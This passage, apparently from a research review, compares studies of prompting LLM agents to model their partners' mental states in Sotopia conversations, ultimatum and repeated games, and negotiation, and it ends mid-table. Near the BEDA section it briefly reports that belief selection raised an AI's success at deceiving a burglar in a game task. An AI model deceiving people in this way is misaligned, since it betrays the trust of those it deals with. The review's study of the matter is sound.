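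Some of the larger gain over all scenarios, from 6.71 to 7.32, could also come from having GPT-4o interpret the conversation. GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B, produced both the list of intentions and the likelihoods, while the plain agent had no such help. A fair test would give the plain agent ordinary notes from GPT-4o. The partner was also GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was guessing the intentions of another copy of itself, which may be easier than guessing a different model's.

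Prompting with intentions also improved goal scores far less than training did. With the same small model, partner and judge, *Sotopia-RL* reports goal scores of 8.31 on all scenarios and 7.17 on the hard set. These scores come from separate runs, but the hard-set gap of more than a point is too large to be explained by noise of the size just described. Goal scores are safer to compare between papers than overall scores, whose range can differ. For example, *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) gives the financial dimension a range of 0 to 10 instead of -5 to 5, which raises the highest possible average from 40/7 to 45/7.

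### Who receives the gain

The table from Xia and colleagues reports scores only for the tested agent. When that agent achieved more of its goals, its partner, GPT-4o, may have gained as well or may have made concessions, so the results are weak evidence about cooperation.

Self-play avoids this problem, but it tests only the case where both agents use the method. Hwang and colleagues also ran the more informative test, which pairs an agent that writes mental states with a partner that does not. They published the agent's score and the pair's average, so the partner's score is twice the average minus the agent's score. The table gives goal scores on the hard set when both models have 7 billion parameters.

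| Pair | Mental-state agent | Plain partner | Average of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plain | – | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| One prompted, one plain | 4.35 | 6.19 | 5.27 |
| One ToMA, one plain | 4.34 | 6.48 | 5.41 |
| Both prompted | 5.86 | – | 5.86 |
| Both ToMA | 6.32 | – | 6.32 |

When only one agent wrote mental states, the pair's average goal score hardly rose. The agent that wrote them scored 0.9 points lower on its goal than agents do when neither writes mental states, and its partner scored 0.9 points higher. The pair gained about 0.6 points on relationship and knowledge combined, so the conversation was probably more pleasant or informative.

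The partner scored higher in every pairing that Hwang and colleagues tested, with partners of 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 7B ToMA agent scored only 4.39 even against a plain 3B partner, which scored 6.07. The researchers swapped the roles in each scenario, so an easier goal cannot explain the difference. However, they did not test a plain agent in the ToMA agent's position, so some other feature of the set-up might have favoured the partner. If not, the most likely explanation is that an agent that considers its partner's wishes becomes more accommodating and a plain partner takes what it is offered, which would be the reverse of the problem found in 2024.

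Hwang and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion, that ToMA improves both its own results and its partner's. They compare it with the prompted agent, and in that comparison they are mostly right. ToMA gave the higher average for the pair in seven of the eight pairings and the higher goal score for itself in five. However, its own goal score was lower than the self-play scores of two plain agents.

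A stronger partner can also take more of the gain. As the plain partner grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters, the 3B ToMA agent's goal score fell from 4.01 to 3.48, while the partner's rose from 5.99 to 7.32. But a stronger partner can also help the other side. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against four partners on scenarios derived from Sotopia. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B achieved its goal 33.5% of the time against another Qwen2.5-7B and 44.6% of the time against the larger Qwen3.5-35B. Training the agent raised its success rate against the original partner to 43.3%, a slightly smaller improvement than changing the partner. The trained LLaMA3.1-8B agent succeeded 50.2% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 70.2% against GPT-5.5, and its relationship scores were also higher with GPT-5.5. A capable partner may be better at finding a solution that suits both sides, or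 may just be more obliging.

The choice of partner can determine whether a method appears to work. In *Sotopia-RL*, the main agent beat one trained only to imitate example conversations by 1.48 goal points on the hard set when the partner was GPT-4o, but by only 0.17 when the partner was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xia and colleagues' method might also have looked considerably better or worse with a different partner.

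Trained agents also still give away too much. Wang and colleagues reward their agents for both goal progress and attention to the relationship, yet they list over-compromise among the remaining failures. They suggest adding a goal floor, a minimum that the agent should not concede, much like a fallback in a negotiation.

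## Prompts about mental states in ultimatum and repeated games

Concessions are easier to count in simple economic games than in Sotopia conversations. In one game, questions about mental states mattered much less than whether the prompt described the agent as greedy, fair or selfless. In another, GPT-4 became a better partner when it first had to predict the other player's move. However, some weaker models played badly even though they predicted their partner's moves almost perfectly.

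### Splitting ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the proposer offers $2 out of $10, the responder can accept and leave the proposer with $8, or refuse and leave both with nothing. A responder that cared only about money would therefore accept even $1. People often reject such low offers, and most consider an even split fair. Every deal is worth $10 in total, so a compromise can prevent a rejection but doesn't increase the joint gain from a deal.

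In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents play a version of the ultimatum game with up to five rounds. If the responder rejects an offer, the proposer makes a new one, and both players get nothing only if all five offers are rejected. The responder therefore loses nothing by rejecting an early offer, and only the last round is a true ultimatum.

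Each agent's prompt described it as greedy (caring only about itself), fair (willing to share equally) or selfless (willing to give everything to others). Yadav and colleagues call these "prosocial beliefs", but in the BDI model they are closer to desires, and "disposition" is a clearer word. The prompt also told every proposer to maximise its own share, so selfless proposers had contradictory instructions.

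Before each move, both agents reasoned privately using the same method. There were five methods: writing nothing, thinking step by step, answering three questions about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, answering the same three about the other player, or answering all six. This is an unusually direct comparison of own-state and partner-state prompting. The experiment ran ten games for each combination of nine disposition pairs, five methods and six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, for a total of 2,700 games.

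### Disposition against reasoning method

Pairs of fair agents reached a deal in every game, nearly always in the first round and on an even split. Greedy proposers reached a deal with selfless responders in 95% of games and with greedy responders in 93.7%. Acceptance rates can therefore be high even when the deals are very lopsided.

Yadav and colleagues also measured how closely the agents followed human norms, using targets derived from experiments with people, mostly in Western countries. A greedy proposer should open by keeping at least 70% of the money, a fair one 50% and a selfless one at most 30%. A greedy responder should accept shares of at least 60%, a fair one exactly 50% and a selfless one at most 40%. The deviation score is the distance from the target, so a greedy proposer that opens by keeping $6 of $10 is $1 off. For rejected offers, a larger distance counts as better because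 it suggests the responder refused something clearly unacceptable. However, that score also depends on how bad the offers were, which the responder does not control.

The table shows, in dollars, how the deviation changes with each part of the set-up. It compares the reasoning methods with chain of thought, and the greedy and selfless dispositions with the fair one.

| Set-up | Opening offers (lower is better) | Accepted offers (lower is better) | Rejected offers (higher is better) |
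|---|---|---|---|
| No private reasoning | -0.14 | +0.26 | -0.39 |
| Own mental state | -0.12 | -0.17 | +0.05 |
| Partner's mental state | -0.16 | -0.03 | -0.14 |
| Both mental states | -0.14 | -0.25 | -0.21 |
| Greedy proposer | +0.62 | +0.43 | +0.54 |
| Selfless proposer | +0.58 | +1.36 | +1.64 |
| Greedy responder | -0.03 | +0.04 | -0.40 |
| Selfless responder | +0.02 | +0.74 | -1.44 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that partner-state prompting suits proposers and that asking about both players suits responders who are deciding whether to accept. The evidence is weak. On opening offers, all three mental-state methods beat chain of thought by 12 to 16 cents, but so did writing no reasoning at all. The ten games in each combination also resemble one another, so they provide less information than ten unrelated games would. When Yadav and colleagues allowed for this, seven of the eight statistically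 significant effects of reasoning method were no longer significant. The remaining one was the advantage of partner-state prompting for opening offers, which is 16 cents out of $10. The effects of the proposer's disposition all remained significant, and most are several times larger.

Fair agents paired with fair agents came closest to human norms overall. The result is less impressive than it sounds because both agents want the split the norm prescribes. Closeness to a norm also differs from cooperation, since a greedy agent improves its closeness score by making greedier offers.

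In a robustness check, Yadav and colleagues widened the target for fair proposers from exactly 50% to anything from 30% to 70%. This could only have brought fair proposers closer to their target, yet greedy and selfless proposers now appeared to follow their norms more closely than fair ones did, by about $1.20. The swing of roughly $1.80 is close to the $2 between an even split and the edge of the new range, so the calculation probably penalised offers for being inside the range. This casts more doubt on the check than on the main comparison.

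The analysis also cannot show whether a greedy agent becomes more stubborn when it writes about its own desires, because the analysis estimates only one average effect for each reasoning method across all dispositions. That comparison would be the most relevant to the 2024 Sotopia result.

### Holding out until the last round

Greedy proposers in the main experiment almost always labelled their opening offers as greedy (896 of 899 games), but on average they settled for 60–64% of the money. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative makes them carry out a selfish role less fully. In the published version of the paper, they claimed that greedy proposers matched human norms better when they chose a strategy that was not greedy. They withdrew this claim in an October 2026 revision because the analysis had included combinations that never occurred.

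The revision also includes a small test of four newer models, with ten games per condition. For three of them, the table shows how much greedy proposers kept on average in completed deals, with the average number of rounds in brackets.

| Model | Responder | No private reasoning | Both mental states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fair | $5.00 (4.9) | $5.10 (4.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Greedy | $5.00 (5.0) | $4.90 (4.4) |
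| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selfless | $8.50 (1.4) | $5.50 (3.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fair | $5.00 (5.0) | $5.00 (5.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Greedy | $5.00 (5.0) | $5.00 (4.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Selfless | $9.00 (1.0) | $8.90 (1.0) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Fair | $7.40 (2.9) | $5.60 (3.8) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Greedy | $8.25 (2.6) | $6.63 (3.3) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Selfless | $6.67 (3.5) | $7.80 (2.2) |

Yadav and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.8 as proposing even splits to fair and greedy responders, but their deviation scores show that its opening offers always met the greedy target of keeping at least $7. The offers that fair responders rejected averaged about $2.50. The agent pressed its demand for four rounds and gave way in the fifth, when another rejection would have left it with nothing. Looking only at the final split would miss this persistence and make the agent seem fair.

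The mental-state questions had no consistent effect. With GPT-5.4 nano, they moved the split closer to even when the responder was fair or greedy. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had the largest effect when the responder was supposed to be selfless. The responder rejected low offers that a selfless player should accept, and so ended up with $4.50 instead of $1.50. Writing down its own desires may have led the responder to defend its own interests, but ten games are weak evidence for this, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no such change.

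Agents can also fail to agree because they are too generous. Two selfless Gemini agents that wrote nothing agreed in only half of their games, because the responder kept refusing offers that gave it too much. When both answered the mental-state questions, they agreed on an even split every time. The same change raised agreement between selfless GPT-5.4 nano agents from 50% to 90%, but lowered it between selfless Claude Opus 4.8 agents from 100% to 80%.

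The agents' moves did not always follow from what they wrote. In one of the paper's transcripts, a selfless Llama 3.1 proposer concludes that it should split the money evenly, then offers $2 and keeps $8. Three of the researchers checked 162 samples of mental-state reasoning and found that reasoning about the partner's state was the least consistent, probably because an agent that writes only about the other player does not explain its own choice. The three agreed fairly well with each other on whether the reasoning matched the move, but poorly on whether it matched the agent's disposition. GPT-4o was a poor substitute for these raters because it tended to approve any legal move, and its ratings of whether a responder's reasoning fitted its disposition barely correlated with theirs (0.03).

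### A partner who takes turns

In the Battle of the Sexes, unlike in the ultimatum game, stubborn players can end up with nothing in every round. Two players each choose football or ballet. The first prefers football and the second prefers ballet. If they choose the same event, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People who play the game repeatedly often take turns, so that each gets their favourite half the time.

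In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models in ten-round games. One was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. The researchers labelled the options with neutral letters instead of "football" and "ballet". One of GPT-4's partners was a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite in all ten rounds, so the two matched in only five. It did the same when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, or presented the game as a joint project.

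GPT-4 could identify the pattern but did not use it when choosing its own moves. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards. When it predicted moves as an observer of the same game between two other players, it was right from the third.

Akata and colleagues therefore prompted GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move and then choose its own move based on that prediction. They call this "social chain of thought". It is much narrower than BDI prompting because the model predicts what the partner will do, not what the partner believes or wants. With this prompt, GPT-4 began taking turns in the fifth round. The table gives the number of matching rounds and the points calculated from the published rates.

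| GPT-4's prompt | Partner | Matching rounds | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Takes turns | 5 | 50 | 35 |
| Prediction first | Takes turns | 8 | 71 | 65 |
| Plain | Always picks its own favourite | 6 | 42 | 60 |
| Prediction first | Always picks its own favourite | 9 | 63 | 90 |
| Prediction first | Plain GPT-4 | 9 | 63 | 90 |

Perfect turn-taking would have given each side 85 points. Because plain GPT-4 failed to take turns, it scored 35 points less than that and its partner scored 50 less. A partner also did better against plain GPT-4 by never giving way, which scored 60 points, than by taking turns, which scored 35.

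The prediction-first prompt increased both sides' scores against either program, but an insistent partner took most of the gain. When only one of two GPT-4 players had the prompt, that player gave in for nine rounds out of ten. Hwang and colleagues' mental-state agents had a similar problem with plain partners in Sotopia. When both GPT-4 players had the prompt, they matched in every round, but always on the first player's favourite. Together they gained as much as they would have by taking turns, but all the extra points went to the first player.

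The benefit carried over to games with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play ten rounds against either plain GPT-4 or the prediction-first version. Those who faced the prediction-first version scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes (standardised effect 0.74, 95% CI 0.32 to 1.15), and the two players chose the same option more often. Participants were also more likely to think they were playing against a person. Unlike in the 2024 Sotopia experiment, the version that seemed more human was also more accommodating.

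The participants also played the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect. Each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and its partner nothing. The prediction-first prompt slightly increased joint cooperation but did not change participants' scores. Sticking to one choice is also less clearly a mistake in this game. When a program defected once and then cooperated, GPT-4 defected in every later round and finished with 90 points to the program's 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have scored 72 and the program 82. GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers pointed out that other players sometimes make mistakes.

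Plain GPT-4 had to answer with a single letter, so these tests cannot separate the effect of predicting the partner from the effect of thinking before choosing. The models are also old, and GPT-4 is the strongest of them.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

The gap between what GPT-4 could predict and what it did fits a distinction drawn in *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), which criticises the usual tests of theory of mind in language models. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, and functional theory of mind is the ability to choose a good response. Most tests measure only the first. That is often good enough for people, because a person who expects a partner to play rock will normally play paper, but a language model may make the prediction and then fail to act on it.

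They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward an agent misses by not playing the best possible response to its partner:

Regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t)

Here r_t is the agent's reward in round t, r*_t is the reward it would have received under the best response, and the sum runs over all rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss -1. Against a partner that always plays rock, playing paper every time earns 1 point per round. An agent that picks its moves at random averages 0, so its regret averages 1 per round.

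In games of 100 rounds, Llama 2 70B Chat predicted its partner's move correctly 92% of the time, yet its regret was 0.86 per round. If it had played the best response to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.12. A basic learning algorithm with no language ability had a regret of 0.08.

Riemer and colleagues then compared prompting methods in rock-paper-scissors, the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma, against partners that always made the same move. The table shows the regret per round for Llama 3 70B.

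| Method | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Chain of thought | 0.21 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
| Chain of thought with three worked examples | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Prediction first | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| Partner's actual move in the prompt | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Basic learning algorithm | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

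No prompting method was best in all three games. Compared with a direct question, asking for a prediction first improved results in two games but slightly worsened them in the Battle of the Sexes, where it had helped GPT-4. It worked better than ordinary chain of thought in two games and worse in the third, so the results don't clearly show that thinking about the partner is more useful than thinking in general.

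In another version of the prediction-first prompt, Mixtral predicted its partner correctly in 97% of rounds of the Battle of the Sexes, but its regret was still 2.08 per round, about the same as without the prediction. Even when the prompt gave Llama 3 the partner's actual move, it did worse than the basic algorithm. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding in Sotopia that telling an agent its partner's true intention barely raised its goal score on hard scenarios. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty with long prompts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama 3 did much better when they removed either the history of the game or the list of payoffs.

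GPT-4 probably gained more from predicting first because it was better at acting on a prediction, and its games had ten rounds instead of a hundred. The prompt can connect a prediction to a choice only if the model can work out which choice follows from the prediction.

An agent can have low regret without cooperating, because regret counts only the agent's own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent whose partner always cooperates has zero regret if it defects every time. Partners that reciprocate are a better test because they make cooperation worthwhile. Riemer and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which had a regret of 0.12 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma against partners that always made the same move. Against a tit-for-tat partner, which reciprocates, its regret rose to 4.79, although it predicted 89% of that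 partner's moves correctly.

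## Multi-issue negotiation when the other side's preferences are known

In repeated games, models often predicted a partner's move correctly but then chose badly. Acting on such knowledge is even harder when bargaining over several issues, because a party that knows what the other side wants must still decide what to offer, what to ask for in return, and when. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a list of the other side's priorities so that they did not have to infer them. The agents understood the list and their deals became slightly more efficient, but the side that held the list did not reliably benefit.

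### A car sale with ten terms

A buyer and a seller negotiate over a car's price, model, colour, interior, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each side has hard limits; for example, the buyer can pay $20,000 to $45,000 and the seller can accept $25,000 to $55,000. Each side also has private weights for the terms. The researchers drew these weights at random for every negotiation, with a few constraints, such as buyers always preferring a lower price.

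An agent's utility U is the weighted sum of the contract's features. To make the two sides comparable, the researchers rescale it:

Ũ = (U − d) / (U_max − d)

Here U_max is the agent's best possible outcome and d is its fallback, so Ũ is 0 if the agent walks away and 1 if it gets its ideal contract. The researchers set the fallback at the value of the worst contract within the agent's limits. Almost any permitted deal is therefore better than none, and both sides lose if the negotiation fails.

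In four conditions of 100 negotiations each, the buyer, the seller, both or neither received the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice to use the other side's critical items as leverage, push for concessions that mattered little to it and give nothing away for free. An informed agent therefore had more help than partner-state prompting provides, because it was given both the priorities it would otherwise have to infer and a strategy for using them. The main model was Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models write private reasoning before each message, so the experiment does not compare negotiation with and without reasoning.

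### Who gained from the list

The table gives the results for Qwen3-235B.

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is less than two, so it could be due to chance. Giving the list only to the buyer had almost no effect.

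Cosentino and colleagues judge the agents by whether they exploited what they knew. A perfectly strategic seller would leave the buyer with barely enough to accept. This standard is harsh for judging cooperation, because a seller that uses its knowledge to please the buyer has done nothing wrong if the pair gains overall. The pair's total rose by just under 5% when both sides had the list of preferences.

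However, these utilities appear to cover only completed deals, as they do in the second experiment. If each failure counts as zero for both sides, the average combined utility is 0.95 when neither side has the list, 0.99 when both do, and 0.87 when only the seller does. The buyer's apparent gain from an informed seller also disappears. The failure rates are noisy, though. When the researchers reran the condition without lists, 5% of negotiations failed instead of 13%.

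With DeepSeek-R1, when only the seller was informed, the buyer again gained (0.070) and the seller did not (it lost 0.016), but this time failures did not increase. When only the buyer was informed, it lost 0.013 and the seller gained 0.037. Both sides gained when both had the list. In both models, no agent clearly benefited from being the only one to know the other's priorities. Similarly, in Sotopia, agents that wrote about mental states scored lower on their own goals than their plain partners did.

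### Concessions that bought nothing

To check whether the agents had understood the list, the researchers used a language model to extract the agents' beliefs about the other side from their private reasoning. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction, such as a lower price. Accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation when agents had the list, and was above chance even when they did not. In one case, the buyer noted before any offer was made that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing, which were the seller's top three priorities. For agents with the list, this mostly tests reading, but it rules out the possibility that they overlooked the information.

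Cosentino and colleagues then measured what each new offer gave away and what it gained:

c = Σ max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

g = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

The concession c covers every feature f that the agent mentions when reasoning about the other side. Δ_f is the change in the agent's offer on that feature, and d_f is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent thinks the other side prefers. The agent's gain g covers its K most important features, and the sign of the weight θ_k gives the direction the agent prefers.

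Suppose a seller believes that the buyer wants a lower price and faster delivery. It cuts the price by 0.2 of its range and the delivery time by 0.1, so c is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The seller itself cares most about a high price and a low trade-in allowance. If it leaves the allowance unchanged, g is (−0.2 + 0)/2 = −0.1. If it also cuts the allowance by 0.4 of its range, g is (−0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.1, so the seller gains something in return for its concession.

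When agents made concessions, g was usually near zero or negative. Qwen sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while the buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least back for its concessions. DeepSeek buyers were more accommodating than Qwen buyers, but sellers of both models made concessions without getting enough in return.

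The measure is biased towards this finding. It doesn't count a concession that the other side repays later, and a price cut by a seller who cares about price automatically lowers g. The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got an average price within $1,000 of what sellers who got their way received. The sellers who gave way could have asked for more, since price made up only 17% of the buyer's utility and these features more than half.

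In the 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price anyone proposed but was only weakly related to how much the buyer or seller cared about price. Opening prices were not assigned at random, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that agents adjusted from the first number instead of looking for a good exchange. GPT-4's habit in Sotopia of opening at its target price would lead to worse prices for the same reason. Understanding the partner's desires better does not help an agent much if it then names a poor opening price.

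### Requiring a trade for every concession

The researchers next tried a template that made the exchange explicit. Before each message, each agent had to name something the other side seemed to want that it could give up with little loss, name something to demand in return, and combine the two into an "if you give me this, I'll give you that" offer. This is fairly close to BDI prompting, because the agent writes down what it thinks the partner wants, what it wants itself, and what it will do.

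The researchers measured efficiency by the distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract, one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. The table again gives results for Qwen3-235B, and the utilities cover only completed deals.

| Priorities known? | Trade template? | Sum of utilities | Distance from efficiency | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.100 | 0.084 | 5% |
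| No | Yes | 1.081 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Yes | No | 1.165 | 0.053 | 13% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.159 | 0.058 | 20% |

Knowing the other side's priorities brought deals closer to efficiency, but the belief-desire-intention template did not. The pattern was the same with DeepSeek-R1, where the template's effects were about the size of the standard errors. The template may also have caused more negotiations to fail, but the rise from 13% to 20% could be chance with 100 negotiations per condition, and the rise with DeepSeek-R1 was only from 11% to 13%.

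Trades that are sensible on their own can conflict. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a trade-in allowance of $7,000, and the seller replied that it would include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Both messages follow the template, but the seller reverses the change the buyer had just requested and doesn't respond to the down payment offer. The template may encourage this by calling for a new trade on nearly every turn, when it would be better to accept or improve the one already proposed.

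The agents lacked a plan that took the other side's reply into account. Cosentino and colleagues suggest that progress will require training on whole negotiations, or searching through possible sequences of offers, instead of prompts that only refine single turns.

### Working out preferences from the conversation

Negotiators seldom know the other side's priorities, so agents usually have to infer them. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used the BDI model to test how well language models do this. The models read conversations from the CaSiNo dataset, in which two people playing campsite neighbours divide packages of food, water and firewood. The models then answered three types of question about each conversation.

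| State | What the model must identify |
|---|---|
| Desire | How a participant ranks the three items |
| Belief | How a participant thinks the other ranks them |
| Intention | What a participant is trying to do with a remark, such as build rapport, describe a need or appeal to fairness |

The correct answers change as the conversation goes on. In one example, a participant says they really need food, so the annotators rank food first for that person. In the next round, the participant asks for all three packages of firewood and one of food, so the annotators move firewood to the top. Models consistently did significantly worse than people, even with chain of thought. The annotators agreed well but not perfectly, with a kappa of 0.83 to 0.85 for the top-ranked item and 0.72 to 0.74 for the middle one.

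These models dated from 2024 or earlier and only observed the negotiations. A more recent study, *Mind or Message?* (2026), had agents hold 160 negotiations in which the partner's preferences and the best possible outcome were exactly defined. The agents nearly always reached a deal but lost 20.5% of the available joint value. In 76.6% of deals, they missed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. This is a worse failure than missing a trade of food for water, because neither side had to give anything up to agree.

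The researchers then kept the transcripts fixed and asked about them 2,880 times, changing one factor at a time. When they changed what the reader of a transcript stood to gain, its estimate of the partner's preferences also changed, although the evidence about the partner was the same. Rewriting the tone of the messages or adding a label for the partner's status had much less effect. The agents were also better at predicting the beliefs their partner would state than at inferring the preferences behind them.

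Cosentino and colleagues' informed agents were given a correct list of the other side's priorities and still used it poorly. Agents without such a list can also go wrong earlier, by assuming the other side shares their own interests. Partner-state prompting requires agents to infer what the partner wants, so a fluent paragraph about the partner's wants may partly reflect the agent's own.

### Tracking beliefs before speaking

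MindDial was an early attempt to connect an agent's inferences about its partner to what it says. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used it in CaSiNo negotiations in *Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling*. Before each message, the agent estimates the split it expects and the split it thinks its partner expects. The system puts both estimates in the prompt and instructs the model to write a reply that will bring them into line. Unlike a BDI prompt, MindDial uses estimates about a specific deal instead of general desires, and its instruction to reconcile them pushes the agent towards agreement.

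Each item is worth 5, 4 or 3 points to an agent, depending on its priorities. There are three packages of each item, and each agent gets 5 points if there is no deal. The table gives the two agents' combined points.

| Model | Estimates in the prompt | Agreement rate | Pareto-efficient deals | Points per completed deal | Points over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 80% | 18% | 33.95 | 29.26 |
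| GPT-3.5 | Both | 86% | 26% | 35.77 | 32.26 |
| GPT-4 | None | 94% | 8% | 35.26 | 33.74 |
| GPT-4 | Own only | 90% | 14% | 35.80 | 33.22 |
| GPT-4 | Partner's only | 92% | 12% | 35.56 | 33.96 |
| GPT-4 | Both | 96% | 20% | 36.04 | 35.00 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | None | 70% | 24% | 35.80 | 28.06 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Both | 92% | 40% | 36.82 | 34.68 |

Using both estimates raised every measure for these models. The LLaMA agent improved most, and over four fifths of its gain came from reaching more deals. Part of the gain may come from extra training, because Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned that model again on dialogues with the estimates added.

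Handing out all nine packages by coin toss would earn the agents a combined 36 points on average, because each agent's three values add up to 12. GPT-4's completed deals were worth slightly less than that without the estimates and the same with them. The best possible total averages 40 over all pairs of rankings, ranging from 36 when both agents rank the items identically to 42 when their rankings are reversed. Qiu and colleagues note that GPT-4 tended toward even splits, such as one package each with the third left unclaimed. The estimates may have reduced this waste, but they did not lead to much trading of low-priority items for high-priority ones.

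The results also bear on own-state prompting. When the prompt included only the agent's own expected split, GPT-4's agreement rate fell from 94% without any estimate to 90%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 80% to 90%. The GPT-4 drop is probably two negotiations, since all the percentages are multiples of 2, which suggests 50 negotiations per condition. Stating the agent's own view of the deal did not consistently reduce agreement, though a forecast of a split is different from a statement of what the agent wants.

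MindDial gives the model all the estimated beliefs and leaves it to decide what to do with them. BEDA, which Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, introduced, chooses which beliefs the model should use. A small classifier, trained separately, estimates whether a fact E is true and whether the partner knows it. The system then selects a fact for the language model to build its message on. Let P_A be the speaker's estimated probability and K_B E the statement that the partner B knows E. For an "alignment" message, the fact must satisfy two conditions:

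P_A(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_A(K_B E) ≥ 1 − ε

The speaker must be nearly certain that the fact is true and that the partner knows it, with the small number ε setting how much doubt is acceptable. For an "adversarial" message, the speaker must instead be nearly certain that the fact is true and that the partner does not know it. In CaSiNo, the model receives one fact of each type: one about the partner's priorities that both sides know, and one about the speaker's priorities that the partner does not yet know. An adversarial message could still help both sides, for example by revealing that the speaker does not care much about water.

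Li and colleagues report that, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-7B, BEDA's completed deals in CaSiNo were worth more than those of MindDial and the other methods. They describe its agreement rate only as competitive. The value of completed deals leaves out failed negotiations, so the result is promising but does not establish a higher joint gain overall. The classifier was also weakest on this task, ordering 74% of item pairs correctly (guessing would get 50%), compared with about 90% accuracy on the other two tasks.

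The advantage of selecting beliefs is clearer in Mutual Friends, a cooperative game in which two players compare private lists to find the one friend they share. The table gives the percentage of games in which they succeeded.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.7 | 75.0 |
| Random beliefs | 14.3 | 75.1 |
| MindDial | 24.3 | 76.0 |
| Chain of thought | 32.6 | 77.9 |
| BEDA | 41.1 | 82.5 |

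Ordinary chain of thought did better than MindDial with both models, so the content of MindDial's estimates may have mattered less than the extra reasoning. BEDA beat both methods. With GPT-3.5, however, the plain and MindDial scores match those Qiu and colleagues had published earlier, so some of BEDA's lead may come from a different version of the model. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded slightly less often with BEDA (31.9%) than without it (33.3%).

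Better use of beliefs can also help an agent deceive. In a third task, a homeowner tries to trick a burglar into opening the wrong container, and BEDA raised the success rate of GPT-4.1 nano from 52.7% to 73.3%.

### Knowing whom to trust

In longer relationships, a negotiator can also learn which parties are worth dealing with. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether this knowledge leads to more agreements. Five agents negotiate a series of 20 projects, each with five issues and four options per issue. A deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's, within at most 15 rounds. One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail. Of the 1,024 possible deals for each project, between seven and ten are acceptable to all four honest agents, who could pass any of these without the saboteur's vote.

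After each negotiation, agents update a trust score from 0 to 1 for every other party, and these scores are all that they carry over to the next. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing the scores:

- The agent counts each party's good and bad actions, and a formula turns the counts into a score. With p positive and n negative observations, adjusted to give older ones less weight, the score is (p + 1)/(p + n + 2).
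- The agent follows a fixed rubric with five measures of how the party voted and what it proposed.
- The agent chooses its own criteria.

Some agents received only the scores, while others also received guidance on interpreting them and using them in proposals and votes. The table gives agreement rates, with ranges covering the three scoring methods. Hard bargainers are honest agents that hold out for more than their fallback.

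| Model | Hard bargainers | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
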